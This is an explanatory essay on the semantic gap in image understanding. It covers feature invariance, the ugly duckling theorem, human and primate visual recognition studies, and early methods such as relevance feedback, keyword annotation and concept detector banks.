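One way to remove the tangle is to make a feature completely invariant, so that every view of an object gives the same value and the whole surface shrinks to a point. This can erase the only difference between two things, as colour proportions did with black, grey and white. A program that ignores rotation can recognise a screw however it lies on a conveyor belt, but it will confuse a 6 with a 9. In a plain typeface, it will also confuse p with d and b with q, and if it ignores mirror images too, it will confuse all four letters.

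Smeulders and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest set of invariances that covers the changes expected in a collection. They add that only the user can specify this set, because it depends on what the user wants, as with any search by example image.

Flattening a surface keeps information that shrinking it to a point would lose. In DiCarlo and Cox's second simulation, a flat cut could separate the two faces, and the pose of each face was still readable from the same 500 responses. When they simulated perfectly invariant cells, identity was just as easy to read, but everything else about the image was lost. Smeulders and colleagues mention a similar alternative to invariance, in which a program records the viewing conditions separately from the object. This rearranges the information without losing any.

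### The ugly duckling theorem

Even with all the information in a usable form, a program has to decide which similarities count. In 1969, Satosi Watanabe proved that there is no neutral way to do this. He showed that if every possible property counts equally, any two different things share as many properties as any other two. Under this result, known as the ugly duckling theorem, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

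The three pictures from the colour histogram example are enough to check this. They can form eight groups, including the empty one, and some description fits each group:

| Group | A description that fits |
|---|---|
| None of them | An X-ray image |
| Noon beach | A beach at noon |
| Desert | A desert |
| Dusk beach | Taken at dusk |
| Noon beach, desert | Taken in full daylight |
| Noon beach, dusk beach | Shows a beach |
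| Desert, dusk beach | Shows a desert or was taken at dusk |
| All three | A photograph |

The two beach pictures share exactly two groups, "shows a beach" and "a photograph". The noon beach and the desert also share exactly two, as do the desert and the dusk beach. In general, n things can form 2ⁿ groups, and every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² of them.

In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson turns this into a score by dividing the number of properties two things share by the number that at least one of them has. Each pair of pictures scores 2/6, or one third. The score is still one third for each pair in any larger finite collection of things.

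An obvious objection is that artificial properties, such as "shows a desert or was taken at dusk", don't matter. Blumson examines attempts to exclude them and finds that several fail. Excluding only the properties that nothing has still leaves every pair with a score of one third. Keeping only the most specific descriptions, such as "a beach at noon", gives each picture a single property, so every pair scores zero. Blumson proposes keeping all the properties but weighting them by how natural or important they are.

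Weighting the properties changes the result. Suppose "shows a beach" counts five times as much as any other property. The two beach pictures then score 6/10, while the noon beach and the desert score 2/10. If "taken in full daylight" gets the extra weight instead, the two scores swap.

The theorem therefore proves that similarity requires a choice of weights, but not that every choice is equally good. It also doesn't explain why colour and texture are poor guides to meaning. A colour histogram already reflects a choice of weights, since it gives no weight to how the colours are arranged, but those weights differ from the user's.

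The theorem also limits the trick that solved the edge problem. For two pixels that can each be 0 or 1, there are 16 possible yes-or-no rules, and any two different images get the same answer from exactly eight of them. If a program added all 16 rules as features, every pair of different images would be equally similar. The product helped because it was the right combination to add. With ten yes-or-no features instead of two, the number of possible rules has 309 digits, so a program couldn't try them all. 37steps, a website on pattern recognition, explains that adding very many combinations also makes a classifier fit its training examples too closely. Researchers therefore tend to keep their original features or add only a few combinations, which leaves them biased towards the features they started with.

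### Giving people the computer's features

To find out whether a program fails because of its features or because of how it uses them, researchers can give the same features to people. If people fail too, the features are probably missing important information.

Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012) wanted to know why a leading object detector had found a car in a patch of water. In *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, they described a program that turned HOG features, the grid of gradient directions described earlier, back into pictures. From about a million image patches, the program learned roughly 1,000 pairs, each made up of a small picture and its HOG values. Given new HOG values, it found a mixture of stored values that came close, then mixed the matching pictures in the same proportions.

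The patch of water looked like a car when rebuilt in this way. Other mistakes also made sense in the rebuilt pictures, including a bus the detector had mistaken for a chair and cherries it had mistaken for a person.

Vondrick and colleagues then rebuilt pictures from 2,000 image patches of objects in 20 categories and asked three people to name the category of each one. Guessing would have been right 5% of the time. People were right 38.3% of the time on average, but 68.2% of the time for television monitors and only 9.1% for potted plants. With the standard diagram of HOG values, in which short lines show the gradient directions, people were right 19.1% of the time. Doctoral students in computer vision were right 23.3% of the time with the same diagram.

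In another experiment, people did the classifying instead of the detector. For each of several categories, Vondrick and colleagues collected about 5,000 patches that the detector had rated highly, of which around 20% really showed the object. Twenty-five people judged each rebuilt picture, and their average answer was its score. People did as well as the detector on cars, slightly better on chairs and slightly worse on people. Cats left the most room for improvement. When people saw the original patches of chairs instead of the rebuilt ones, they were almost always right.

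Vondrick and colleagues concluded that "the features are to blame" and that a better learning method or more data would probably not remove these false alarms. The results for chairs support this conclusion, because people who could recognise the chairs in the photographs often couldn't recognise them from HOG. The results for cats point to a different problem. If people can get more out of the same HOG values than the detector could, the values contain information the detector wasn't using.

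The rebuilt pictures are an imperfect test, though. *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), a longer version of the study, reports that a much slower method, running for days, recovered more fine detail. Some of the difficulty may therefore have come from the rebuilding and not from HOG. The rebuilding can also add information. HOG doesn't record colour, but one version often gave grass and sky the right colours because it had learned from other photographs what colour such patterns usually are. The longer paper also makes a more cautious claim, attributing only "these particular failures" to HOG.

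Parikh and Zitnick (2010), in *The Role of Features, Algorithms and Data in Visual Recognition*, went further by preventing people from using their knowledge of the world. They displayed each image's features as a grid of coloured blocks, so nobody could recognise a street or a dog. People saw a few labelled grids from each category and then sorted new ones. Ten standard learning methods did the same task with the same feature values. The images came from five datasets covering indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and objects. The features included colour histograms, texture histograms and a summary of the overall layout.

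People did consistently worse than the best of the ten methods, and about as well as simply copying the label of the most similar example. Their accuracy stopped improving after four to sixteen examples per category, while the programs kept improving. On the original photographs, people were far better than the programs for the harder image sets. Parikh and Zitnick blamed the features, because people had no advantage when they had to use the computer's features instead of the photographs. In a statistical comparison of the programs' results, the choice of features also mattered more than the learning method or the number of examples. The exception was the indoor scenes, where the programs did badly with all settings.

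There are two reasons not to rely too much on this ranking. Parikh and Zitnick varied the number of examples only from 2 to 100 per category, so they couldn't measure the effect of a million. For objects, the most useful features were descriptions supplied by people, such as "furry" or "has a head". Parikh and Zitnick warn that someone may call an object furry only after recognising it as a cat, in which case the feature already contains the answer.

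The way the numbers were displayed also affected accuracy. On one task, people got 34% right with coloured bars and 50% with the coloured grid. Parikh and Zitnick, in *Human-Debugging of Machines*, acknowledge that the results depend on the display and that such tasks may not be natural for people. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well people learn from ordinary images.

A later study, *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (2022), used displays that were easier to understand. It gave 109 people images that contained only the shape, only the texture or only the colour of an object. Their accuracy was similar to that of neural networks given the same images. This fits the view that missing information limits both people and programs.

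### Is it only a shortage of data?

Someone might object that the features were good enough but the programs had too few examples. The programs in Parikh and Zitnick's study did improve with every increase in examples.

More training examples can't recover information that the features leave out. Suppose an image of a cat and an image of a dog produce the same feature values. Any rule that uses only those values must give both images the same label. If half of the images with those values show cats and half show dogs, the best possible accuracy on them is 50%, regardless of the number of training examples.

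Tangled information is different, because a program can still use it if it has enough examples. The program could store so many views of each object that any new image would be close to one of them. But the number of views multiplies with each property that can vary. If two directions of rotation, two of position, size and lighting can each take ten values, a single object has one million (10⁶) views. Good features make many of those views alike, so the program needs fewer examples.

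Results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, help separate the effect of features from the effect of data. *Bridging Gap between Image Pixels and Semantics via Supervision* (Duan and Kuo, 2021) lists the accuracy of different methods and marks which of them used extra training data. A method based on SIFT features reached 50.9% in 2010. AlexNet, a convolutional network, reached 63.3% in 2012, and a later network reached 82.7% in 2017. None of the three used extra training data, so more data can't explain the rise of almost 32 percentage points.

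Still, the networks needed many labelled photographs to learn from. Duan and Kuo attribute the narrowing of the semantic gap mostly to training with labels, and they blame the weakness of older systems on both limited features and too few labelled examples. These two problems are connected because a network uses its examples to set its features. If a cat and a dog have the same SIFT or HOG values, more examples won't help a program tell them apart by those values, because the examples don't change how the values are calculated. A network can adjust its own calculation until the two animals get different values, as long as their pixels differ.

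## How do people recognise what a picture shows?

People recognise far more from a photograph than from its HOG values, so the eye and brain must extract something more useful from the light. They also do this quickly. In *Speed of processing in the human visual system* (1996), Thorpe and colleagues showed viewers photographs they had never seen before, each for only 20 milliseconds (ms), and asked them to respond only if the photograph contained an animal. Electrodes on the scalp showed that the viewers' brain activity began to differ between animal and non-animal scenes about 150 ms after the photograph appeared.

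This difference alone doesn't prove that the brain recognised an animal, because the two kinds of photograph might also differ in colour or brightness. In *Ultra-rapid object detection with saccadic eye movements*, Kirchner and Thorpe (2006) acknowledge that the meaning of such signals is controversial, so they measured behaviour instead. Fifteen people saw two photographs side by side for 20 ms and had to look towards the one with an animal as fast as possible. They were right 90.1% of the time. Their median response time was 228 ms, but correct eye movements already outnumbered wrong ones at about 120 ms. Preparing an eye movement takes 20 to 25 ms, which leaves roughly 100 ms for vision.

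The 120 ms figure comes from pooling everyone's responses. For individuals, the earliest reliable responses ranged from 120 to 230 ms. People did about as well with new photographs as with repeated ones, so they weren't relying on memories of particular pictures.

They might still have judged from the general look of the scene without finding the animal, since a forest is more likely to contain one than an office is. Crouzet, Joubert and colleagues (2012) tested this idea in *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category* and concluded that people detect the animal before they recognise the kind of scene. But "animal" is only a broad label on the ladder of levels, and these experiments don't show that anyone understands within 150 ms what the animal is doing.

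People need little detail to recognise what a picture shows. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman (2008) found that colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels are usually enough to recognise a scene and several of the objects in it. Such a picture has about a thousandth as many pixels as a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel photograph. Biederman and Ju (1988) found that people name objects in simple line drawings about as quickly as in colour photographs, although the drawings have no colour or texture.

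### From the retina to the inferior temporal cortex

Recognition depends mainly on a chain of brain areas called the ventral visual pathway. *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* lists the stages in order: retinal ganglion cells, the lateral geniculate nucleus, the areas V1, V2 and V4, and the inferior temporal (IT) cortex.

Ganglion cells in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, send signals to the brain through the optic nerve. Many of these cells respond to a difference in light between a small spot and its surroundings, so they react strongly to the edge of a white mug and weakly to the evenly lit wall behind it. The lateral geniculate nucleus, deep in the brain, passes the signals to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head.

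Neurons in V1 respond best to edges in a particular direction, to movement or to colour, as *Animal Detection in Natural Images* explains. A V1 neuron that responds best to vertical edges behaves much like one of the Gabor filters used to measure texture. V2 and V4 combine such signals into corners, curves and more complex patterns. Each neuron in these areas also covers a larger part of the scene than the neurons that feed into it, because it collects signals from many of them.

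In IT cortex, near the end of the pathway, neurons respond differently to different objects and even to different faces. According to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, their responses also tolerate changes in an object's position, size, pose and background. This is the untangling that DiCarlo and Cox described, and it means a simple weighted sum of IT activity can often identify the object.

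People move their eyes every 200 to 250 ms, and the brain can often recognise an object within that time.

### What feedback adds

Every forward connection in the ventral pathway comes with one or more connections that run backwards or sideways. Neuroscientists call processing recurrent if it uses these backward or sideways connections, and feedforward if it uses only forward ones. Animal detection is so fast that it seems to leave little time for recurrent processing, but *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* cites evidence that feedback from one area can affect the area below it in as little as 10 ms.

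Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) looked for images that require this extra processing. Two monkeys and 88 people saw 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and cars. Many of the objects were partly hidden or in front of unrelated backgrounds. Each image appeared for 100 ms, and the viewer then chose which of two objects it showed. The researchers gave the same task to AlexNet, a feedforward network.

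Researchers found 266 "challenge" images, which monkeys recognised much better than AlexNet did, and 149 control images, on which both did about equally well. They then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex and calculated how long after an image appeared its object could be identified from the neural activity as reliably as the monkeys identified it. The median was 115 ms for control images and 145 ms for challenge images. IT neurons started responding to both sets at practically the same time, so the extra 30 ms came from further processing, not from signals arriving late.

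AlexNet-like networks predicted about half of the variation in the earliest IT responses, but less than a fifth between 150 and 200 ms. Networks with many more layers predicted the late responses better, and so did smaller networks with recurrent connections. Kar and colleagues suggest that recurrence can do the same job as extra layers. Passing signals through the same group of neurons several times is rather like passing them through several layers.

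Backward masking tests the role of feedback more directly than recording a delay, which could have other causes. A meaningless pattern follows the picture so quickly that it disrupts feedback while leaving the first forward sweep mostly intact. In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) showed people 24 everyday objects with a mask either 17 ms or 600 ms after the picture. In the scalp-electrode part of the experiment, people were right about 79% of the time with the early mask and 88% with the late one, compared with 50% for guessing.

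In the brain recordings, the effects of recurrence appeared at about 100 ms in early visual areas, and at about 175 and 300 ms in an object-sensitive region further along. To judge what had changed, Xie and colleagues compared this region's activity with the layers of AlexNet. With feedback intact, the activity more closely resembled the later layers, which respond to more complex features.

Feedback may help the brain without being necessary for a computer. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) gave 15 networks and 231 people the same eight-category task. They hid up to 80% of each object, scrambled parts of the image or added clutter. Masking reduced people's accuracy on the difficult images but had no clear effect on the easy ones, as expected if difficult images need feedback. For networks of the same size,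 however, recurrent connections made no significant difference to accuracy, and the most accurate network had none.

This weakens the argument that networks fail on difficult images because they lack feedback, but it doesn't show that the brain could do without feedback. The skull has limited room for extra layers, so reusing the same neurons may be the practical solution. Maniquet and colleagues also found that their different kinds of recurrence behaved much alike, which suggests that the networks copy the brain's varied connections poorly.

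### Seeing with knowledge

Through feedback, what a person already knows can affect how they interpret a picture. Mooney images, named after the psychologist Craig Mooney, show how large this effect can be. Researchers usually make them by blurring a black-and-white photograph, then turning every pixel above a certain brightness white and the rest black (Reining, Matthies and colleagues, *MooneyMaker*, 2026). This makes the edge of a shadow look the same as the edge of an object, so many people see only blotches. After seeing the original photograph, they can usually find the object.

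In *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior* (2019), Flounders, González-García and colleagues measured this with 18 people and 33 Mooney images. Each image appeared six times before its original photograph and six times afterwards. On average, people recognised 34.0% of the images before seeing the photographs and 87.4% afterwards. Seeing a Mooney image repeatedly didn't help by itself, and unrelated photographs didn't produce a comparable improvement.

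The pixels were identical before and after, so the added information came from the viewer's memory. A program can use the same kind of outside knowledge to guess the colour of a lawn in a black-and-white picture. But people may partly be remembering the photograph. Someone who has just seen a photograph of a cow can answer "cow" after recognising a single blotch, even if they can't see where the cow's legs are.

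The brain recordings suggest that knowledge affects processing before people reach an answer, although its effect is slow. Flounders and colleagues found that once people had seen the original photographs, brain activity for different Mooney images became more distinct from about 500 ms after an image appeared. Even then, people take about 1.2 seconds to recognise such images. A brain-scan version of the experiment, *Content-specific activity in frontoparietal and default-mode networks during prior-guided visual perception*, found information about the individual images in networks well outside the visual cortex. Recognising a Mooney image in this way is a different process from quickly detecting an animal in a clear photograph.

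Knowledge about scenes also affects how people see objects. Davenport and Potter (2004) briefly showed people pictures of an object or person in a fitting or unfitting setting, such as a footballer on a pitch or in a church. People named the footballer more accurately when he was on the pitch. They also recognised the setting more easily when the object fitted it.

Context helps because objects and settings usually go together, but it can also mislead. *Ultra-rapid object categorization in real-world scenes with top-down manipulations* examined five small, briefly shown images that people mostly got wrong. One likely reason is that they confused the target with the objects around it. The object detector Faster R-CNN recognised all five.

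### How little is enough?

If people can fill in so much from knowledge, a small piece of a picture might be enough for them to recognise what it shows. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest pieces that people could still recognise. They started with a recognisable picture and made five slightly reduced versions, four by cropping it and one by lowering its resolution. If people recognised one of the five, the researchers reduced that version again in the same way. They stopped when people could recognise a piece but none of its five reduced versions, and called this piece a minimal image.

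Seeing a larger piece first would have given the answer away, as with Mooney images, so each new version needed new viewers. Ullman, in *Minimal Images Class*, puts the total at over 15,000 people. He also gives examples of how suddenly recognition can fail:

| Example | Recognised the minimal image | Recognised the reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| First | 93% | 3% |
| Second | 79% | 0% |
| Third | 88% | 14% |
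| Fourth | 88% | 16% |

The computer models of the time, including neural networks, recognised minimal images less well than people did. Their results fell by an average of 0.14, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a minimal image and its reduced version, much less than people's did. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features and processes that these models lacked.

The comparison was unfair to the models in one respect. The researchers had chosen pieces that people could only just recognise, and a program's limit could be different. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* repeated the search using a network to decide when a piece was no longer recognisable. At this network's limit, its confidence in the correct answer fell by 0.99 on average.

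Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, found such drops to be even more common in networks than in people. A network often classified one piece of a photograph correctly and another incorrectly, although the two differed by a single row or column of pixels. These pieces were often larger than the average human minimal image. Sudden failure is therefore not unique to human vision. The 2016 findings that people and networks need different pieces, and that people can often manage with less, still hold.

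In newer tests, people do better than models on some tasks and worse on others. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether people and vision-language models can combine local cues into a whole. On the same 60 items, two people averaged 66.67%, while GLM-5V-Turbo, Qwen3.7-Plus and GPT-5.5 scored 28.33%, 30.00% and 18.33%. Two people are too few for a precise human score, but the difference is large. In a comparison with seven people, the best model scored 88.24% on one family of tasks, where people averaged 71.43%, but 17.54% on another, where people averaged 88.57%.

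*Semantic Apertures* (2026) tested how well people and models recognise an object in a composite image despite competing visual content. On 498 such images with ten possible answers each, people scored 69.9%, gpt-6-luna 51.6% and gemini-3.8-flash 79.3%. People therefore no longer outperform all models at recognising objects from poor evidence, at least when choosing from a short list.

### What experience supplies

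A child learns to see from a moving world, whereas most networks learn from separate photographs. When someone walks around a chair, the chair's image changes continuously, which shows that the different views belong to the same object. Nearby things also move across their view faster than distant ones, which helps them tell a toy car nearby from a real one further away.

In *Hierarchical Abstraction Enables Human-Like 3D Object Recognition in Deep Learning Models*, Fu, Kellman and Lu (2025) show how much motion can help people recognise objects. They represented objects such as chairs, pianos and lamps as clouds of 1,024 surface points, without lines, colours or shading. With only 20% of the points, people who watched the clouds rotate chose the right name from ten options 86.4% of the time. One network scored 48.6% and another 87.1%. However, the networks received each point's 3D position,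 while people had to work out depth from the movement of black dots on a flat screen.

Fu and colleagues cite earlier findings that infants perceive three-dimensional shape early on. Between 18 and 24 months, children begin to extend the name of an object to others of the same shape, relying less on texture. Their vocabulary grows at the same time, so it's hard to tell whether learning words makes them attend to shape or attending to shape helps them learn words.

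People also learn about shape through touch. Held, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2011) tested five people in India, aged 8 to 17, who were born blind and had recently had operations to give them sight. They could match one solid shape to another by touch 98% of the time and by sight 92%. When they felt a shape and then had to pick it out by sight, they scored only 58%, not reliably better than guessing. Those retested later did much better, one of them within days. People evidently have to learn how the feel of a shape relates to its look, but they can do so quickly.

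Learning to use sight may depend on action as well as on what the eyes take in. In an experiment by Held and Hein (1963), one kitten walked around a striped cylinder while pulling another in a carriage. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten learned to guide its movements by sight, for example to avoid a drop. The experiment tested movement, not recognition, so it doesn't show that a program needs a body to label a photograph.

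Newborns see only coarse detail, and their sight takes years to become sharp. This early blur might help them learn, because a blurred image forces a learner to rely on large structures. Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018) tested the idea by training a network on blurred photographs of faces first and sharp ones later. It recognised faces across different levels of blur better than a network trained only on sharp faces.

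In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks while gradually improving their sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour, following measurements of how children's vision develops. These networks relied more on shape and coped better with distorted images than networks with ordinary training. However, they still learned from labelled photographs rather than from a child's surroundings.

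Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn on one child's head between the ages of 6 and 25 months, together with the words spoken nearby. When the network had to match a word such as "ball" to one of four pictures, it was right about 62% of the time. A network can therefore learn some links between words and objects from limited everyday experience, even without feedback from touch or action, although the child would have understood far more.

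### Built in or learned?

People's ability to recognise what a picture shows might come from structure present at birth, the kind of experience they have, feedback or general knowledge. More than one of these could contribute, and experiments can vary one factor at a time.

Raising animals under controlled conditions can separate the effects of built-in structure from those of experience. Wood (2013) kept newly hatched chicks in chambers where the only object they saw was a virtual one, shown from a limited range of angles. Most could later recognise it from new angles. They had very little experience, so their brains must have started with some way of relating different views. Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) raised monkeys without letting them see faces. The monkeys didn't develop the usual face-selective areas in IT cortex, although they did develop areas for hands. The two results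 fit together if brains start with general ways of learning about objects, and experience determines which objects get specialised areas.

The equivalent test for networks is to keep the design the same and change only the training images. The experiments with blurred or gradually improving sight do this, and they show that the kind of experience matters, though not that human infants benefit for the same reason.

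Researchers can test feedback by interrupting it. Kar and DiCarlo (2021) temporarily silenced part of monkeys' prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The monkeys became worse at recognising objects, especially in images that IT cortex normally takes longer to solve. This experiment is stronger evidence for feedback than the 30 ms delay, because it changed the brain's processing instead of only timing it.

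General knowledge is the least likely explanation for basic recognition, since animals without language can recognise objects well. Muratore, Alemi and Zoccolan (2025), in *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network*, analysed experiments in which rats recognised objects despite changes in size, position and rotation. The rats also recognised partly hidden objects and outlines. A convolutional network matched their pattern of successes on these harder tasks only in its final layers, and the rats relied on the same features more consistently than the network did. Rats see poorly and do not know what a lamp is for, so this kind of recognition requires neither sharp sight nor human knowledge. But the experiments used few objects, and none required a rat to identify a category such as "furniture".

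Language could still influence how people see. Models trained on images and text often predict activity in the human visual cortex well, but this doesn't prove that language has shaped that activity. *Language modulates vision* (2025) notes that models trained on text alone predict activity in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys, which have no language, about as well as vision models do. The similarity may therefore come from the world that both images and words describe. People with brain injuries offer a better test. If language shapes vision, damage to the connections between language and visual areas should make visual activity less like that of models trained with text.

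### Where human sight fails

Human vision is a poor standard of perfection, because people miss much of what is in front of them. Only the centre of the eye's view is sharp, and further out, nearby objects can also make things harder to recognise. A letter seen from the corner of the eye may be easy to read alone but unreadable when other letters are close to it, an effect called crowding. As a rough rule, other letters interfere if their distance from the letter is less than half the distance from that letter to the point where the person is looking.

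One explanation is that peripheral vision summarises features over whole regions, as texture statistics do, so a person can tell that there are strokes and curves but not which letter each belongs to. Such a summary is enough for some purposes. *Differential Visual Processing of Animal Images, with and without Conscious Awareness* notes that people can quickly detect animals without looking straight at them.

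Illusions show that the brain doesn't simply measure the image. After someone watches steady movement in one direction, a stationary object can seem displaced in the opposite direction. Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) describes an experiment at York University in which people reported this shift and the position encoded in monkeys' IT cortex shifted the same way. Standard vision networks showed no such effect, so they located the object correctly when people did not. This is expected of a network that processes each picture separately, because it has no record of the earlier movement.

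People also miss large changes if something interrupts their view. In an experiment by Simons and Levin (1998), a stranger asked passers-by for directions. Two people then carried a door between the stranger and the passer-by, and another person took the stranger's place behind it. Eight of the fifteen passers-by kept giving directions without noticing the switch. They understood that someone needed directions, but remembered too little visual detail to tell the two strangers apart.

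## How have computers been taught what images mean?

People may not notice when one stranger is replaced by another, but they can tell at a glance whether a photograph is the kind they wanted. They can also name what it shows or write a caption for it. Programs have learned from these reactions, labels and captions, which show what differences matter to people in a way that pixel values don't.

### Learning from a user's reactions

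Relevance feedback starts with a search that has partly failed. The program shows its first results, the user marks some as relevant and others as irrelevant, and the program adjusts the query and searches again. The method comes from text search, where its best-known form is the Rocchio update:

new query = α · (old query) + β · (average of relevant images) − γ · (average of irrelevant images)

Each image is a list of feature values, and α, β and γ set how much the three parts count. Take the three colour histograms from earlier, with their shares of blue, tan and other colours. The user searches with the beach at noon, marks the same beach at dusk as relevant, and marks the desert as irrelevant. With α = 1, β = 0.75 and γ = 0.25, the update is:

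| | Blue | Tan | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old query (noon beach) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Plus 0.75 × dusk beach | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| Minus 0.25 × desert | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| New query | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.73 |

The program can rank the pictures by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. Under the old query, the desert scores 0.98 and the dusk beach 0.27. After one round, the new query ranks both beaches ahead of the desert, with scores of 0.86 for the dusk beach, 0.72 for the noon beach and 0.66 for the desert.

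The program still has no concept of a beach. A photograph of a dim street with the same proportions of each colour as the dusk beach would also score 0.86. The user could mark the street as irrelevant, but the two pictures would still score the same after any update because their feature values are identical.

*Relevance Feedback* (Rui, Huang and colleagues, 1998) used people's reactions to search results to change the weights of the features instead of moving the query. Earlier systems had asked users to set these weights themselves, which required them to know what a texture statistic was. Now users only graded each result on a five-step scale from highly relevant to highly non-relevant. If the pictures they liked had similar textures but different colours, the program gave texture more weight in the next round. Two people who start from the same picture can therefore end up with different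 weights, which suits the last clause of the definition of the semantic gap.

The method assumes that some mixture of low-level features matches what the user has in mind. According to Rui and colleagues, this is plausible for something like a fresh apple, which has a typical colour and shape, but not for something like an ancient vase with a sophisticated design.

One user's feedback also helps with only one search. Search engines can overcome this limit by collecting feedback from all their users. Barz and Denzler describe a Google system called OASIS, which learned a general measure of similarity from over two million images and about 150,000 queries from real users, treating clicks on the results as a sign of relevance. OASIS still represented images with hand-designed features, so it could learn only which of those features to rely on.

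### Learning from keywords

A keyword stays useful for longer than a reaction, because once one person has added it, every later search can use it. Most keywords are attached to a whole picture rather than to the part they describe, so a program given a photograph labelled "tiger" and "grass" has to work out which region is the tiger.

Duygulu, Barnard and colleagues (2002), in *Object Recognition as Machine Translation*, treated this as learning a dictionary from translated texts. A translator with many pairs of French and English sentences can work out which words correspond, because the same words keep turning up together. The program divided each image into regions, which took the place of the French words. It described each region by 33 measurements of colour, texture and shape, and sorted the regions into 500 types.

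It then estimated the probability of each word for each type of region using a method called expectation maximisation. Suppose the first picture has an orange striped region and a green region, with the words "tiger" and "grass". The second has a green region and a blue region, with the words "grass" and "sky". The program starts with no evidence about which word belongs to which region, so it splits each word equally between the regions of its picture. Green regions are then assigned half of "tiger", half of "sky" and two halves of "grass", which gives "grass" a probability of 0.50 for green regions. The next round splits the words using these new probabilities. Two thirds of "tiger" now goes to the striped region, and the probability of "grass" for green regions rises to 0.60. Further rounds make the dictionary more definite.

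Duygulu and colleagues trained the program on 4,500 stock photographs from the Corel collection, labeled from a vocabulary of 371 words. Only 80 of those words were the most likely choice for any type of region, so the program could never use the other 291. Some failures occurred because the features didn't distinguish between objects such as an eagle and a jet, which were both large dark regions of about the same shape. Others came from the labels, as when "polar" appeared so reliably with "bear" that the program couldn't learn from the data what each word meant separately.

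Six years later, Makadia, Pavlovic and Kumar, in *A New Baseline for Image Annotation*, asked whether the complexity of such models was justified. Their simpler method averaged seven measures of colour and texture to find the most similar training pictures, then copied their keywords. On 5,000 Corel images, its precision and recall per keyword averaged 27% and 32%, compared with 23% and 29% for the best of the more complicated methods they listed.

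The method made the mistakes one would expect from matching colours and textures. For a fox in a snowy wood, it gave the keywords "bear", "snow", "wood", "deer" and "white-tailed". Its results also depended on the test pictures. Makadia and colleagues mention that critics thought the Corel pictures too alike, and copying keywords works well when a close match is usually available. On a more varied set that players had labelled in an online game, precision fell to 22% and recall to 25%.

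### Banks of concept detectors

Researchers working on video instead built a separate detector for each concept. The first detectors used hand-written rules to find sunsets, news presenters or cityscapes. Snoek and Worring point out in *Concept-Based Video Retrieval* (2009) that nobody could write such rules for every concept, so researchers turned to a general method. A program divides the video into shots, takes one frame from each and measures its features. It learns from frames that people have labelled as showing or not showing a flag, for example, and then estimates the probability that a new frame shows one. The same method works for kitchens or telephones, as long as someone supplies the labels.

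Two of the largest sets of labels covered television news. MediaMill had 101 concepts, and the Large-Scale Concept Ontology for Multimedia (LSCOM) had 449, chosen because they were useful for searching, visible to people and probably detectable.

An ontology is a list of concepts and the relations between them, for example that every poodle is a dog and every dog is an animal. With these relations, a search for "dog" can return a shot labeled only "poodle". LSCOM links its concepts to Cyc, a large hand-built store of general knowledge. Such relations also capture similarities that aren't visible. Barz and Denzler observe that a caterpillar and a butterfly don't look much alike, yet people generally consider them closer in meaning than a human and an ape.

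Detectors for common concepts such as faces and outdoor scenes, which had many training examples, worked fairly well. Most of the others had few examples and performed moderately. A handful did well despite having few examples, but Snoek and Worring found that these were recognising repeats of the same television commercials, so they would have been useless on other footage.

### How many concepts would fill the gap?

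Hauptmann, Yan and Lin (2007), in *How many high-level concepts will fill the semantic gap in news video*, asked how many detectors a search engine would need if each covered one concept. They estimated that, for broadcast news, fewer than 5,000 would probably give results about as good as those of text search on the web, even if each detector had a mean average precision of only 10%.

Average precision is higher when a program puts relevant results near the top. It is the average of the precision at each relevant result, where precision is the share of results up to that point that are relevant. If a collection has three relevant shots and they come first, third and sixth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3, or about 0.72. A detector that scores 10% is therefore poor. If only one shot showed the concept, that score would mean the shot came tenth.

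Many poor detectors can be useful together because their errors partly cancel out. If 100 detectors each answer the same yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. In practice, detectors' errors are not very independent. For example, several detectors that rely on the same colour histogram are likely to misclassify the same orange sunset.

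Hauptmann, Yan and Lin based the estimate on a simulation. They started with people's labels for 300 LSCOM concepts, added errors to imitate imperfect detectors, measured how well the resulting search worked, and extrapolated to larger numbers of concepts. *Simulating the future of concept-based video retrieval under improved detector performance* (Aly, Hiemstra and colleagues, 2011) describes the method. Each detector produced +1 for yes or −1 for no, and all were equally accurate. A shot's search score was a weighted sum of these outputs. In a search for ships, "boat" might have a weight of 0.6, "water" 0.4 and "indoors" −0.3. A shot of a boat at sea would then score 1.3, an empty beach 0.1 and a news studio −1.3.

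The choice of weights was the most optimistic part of the simulation. For each query, the program picked the weights that gave the best possible results, which it could do only because it already had the correct answers. Hauptmann, Yan and Lin then assumed that realistic weights would do half as well. Hauptmann, Yan and colleagues found in a companion paper, *Can High-Level Concepts Fill the Semantic Gap in Video Retrieval?* (2007), that people couldn't predict which concepts would help their own searches, so choosing good weights was a serious problem in itself.

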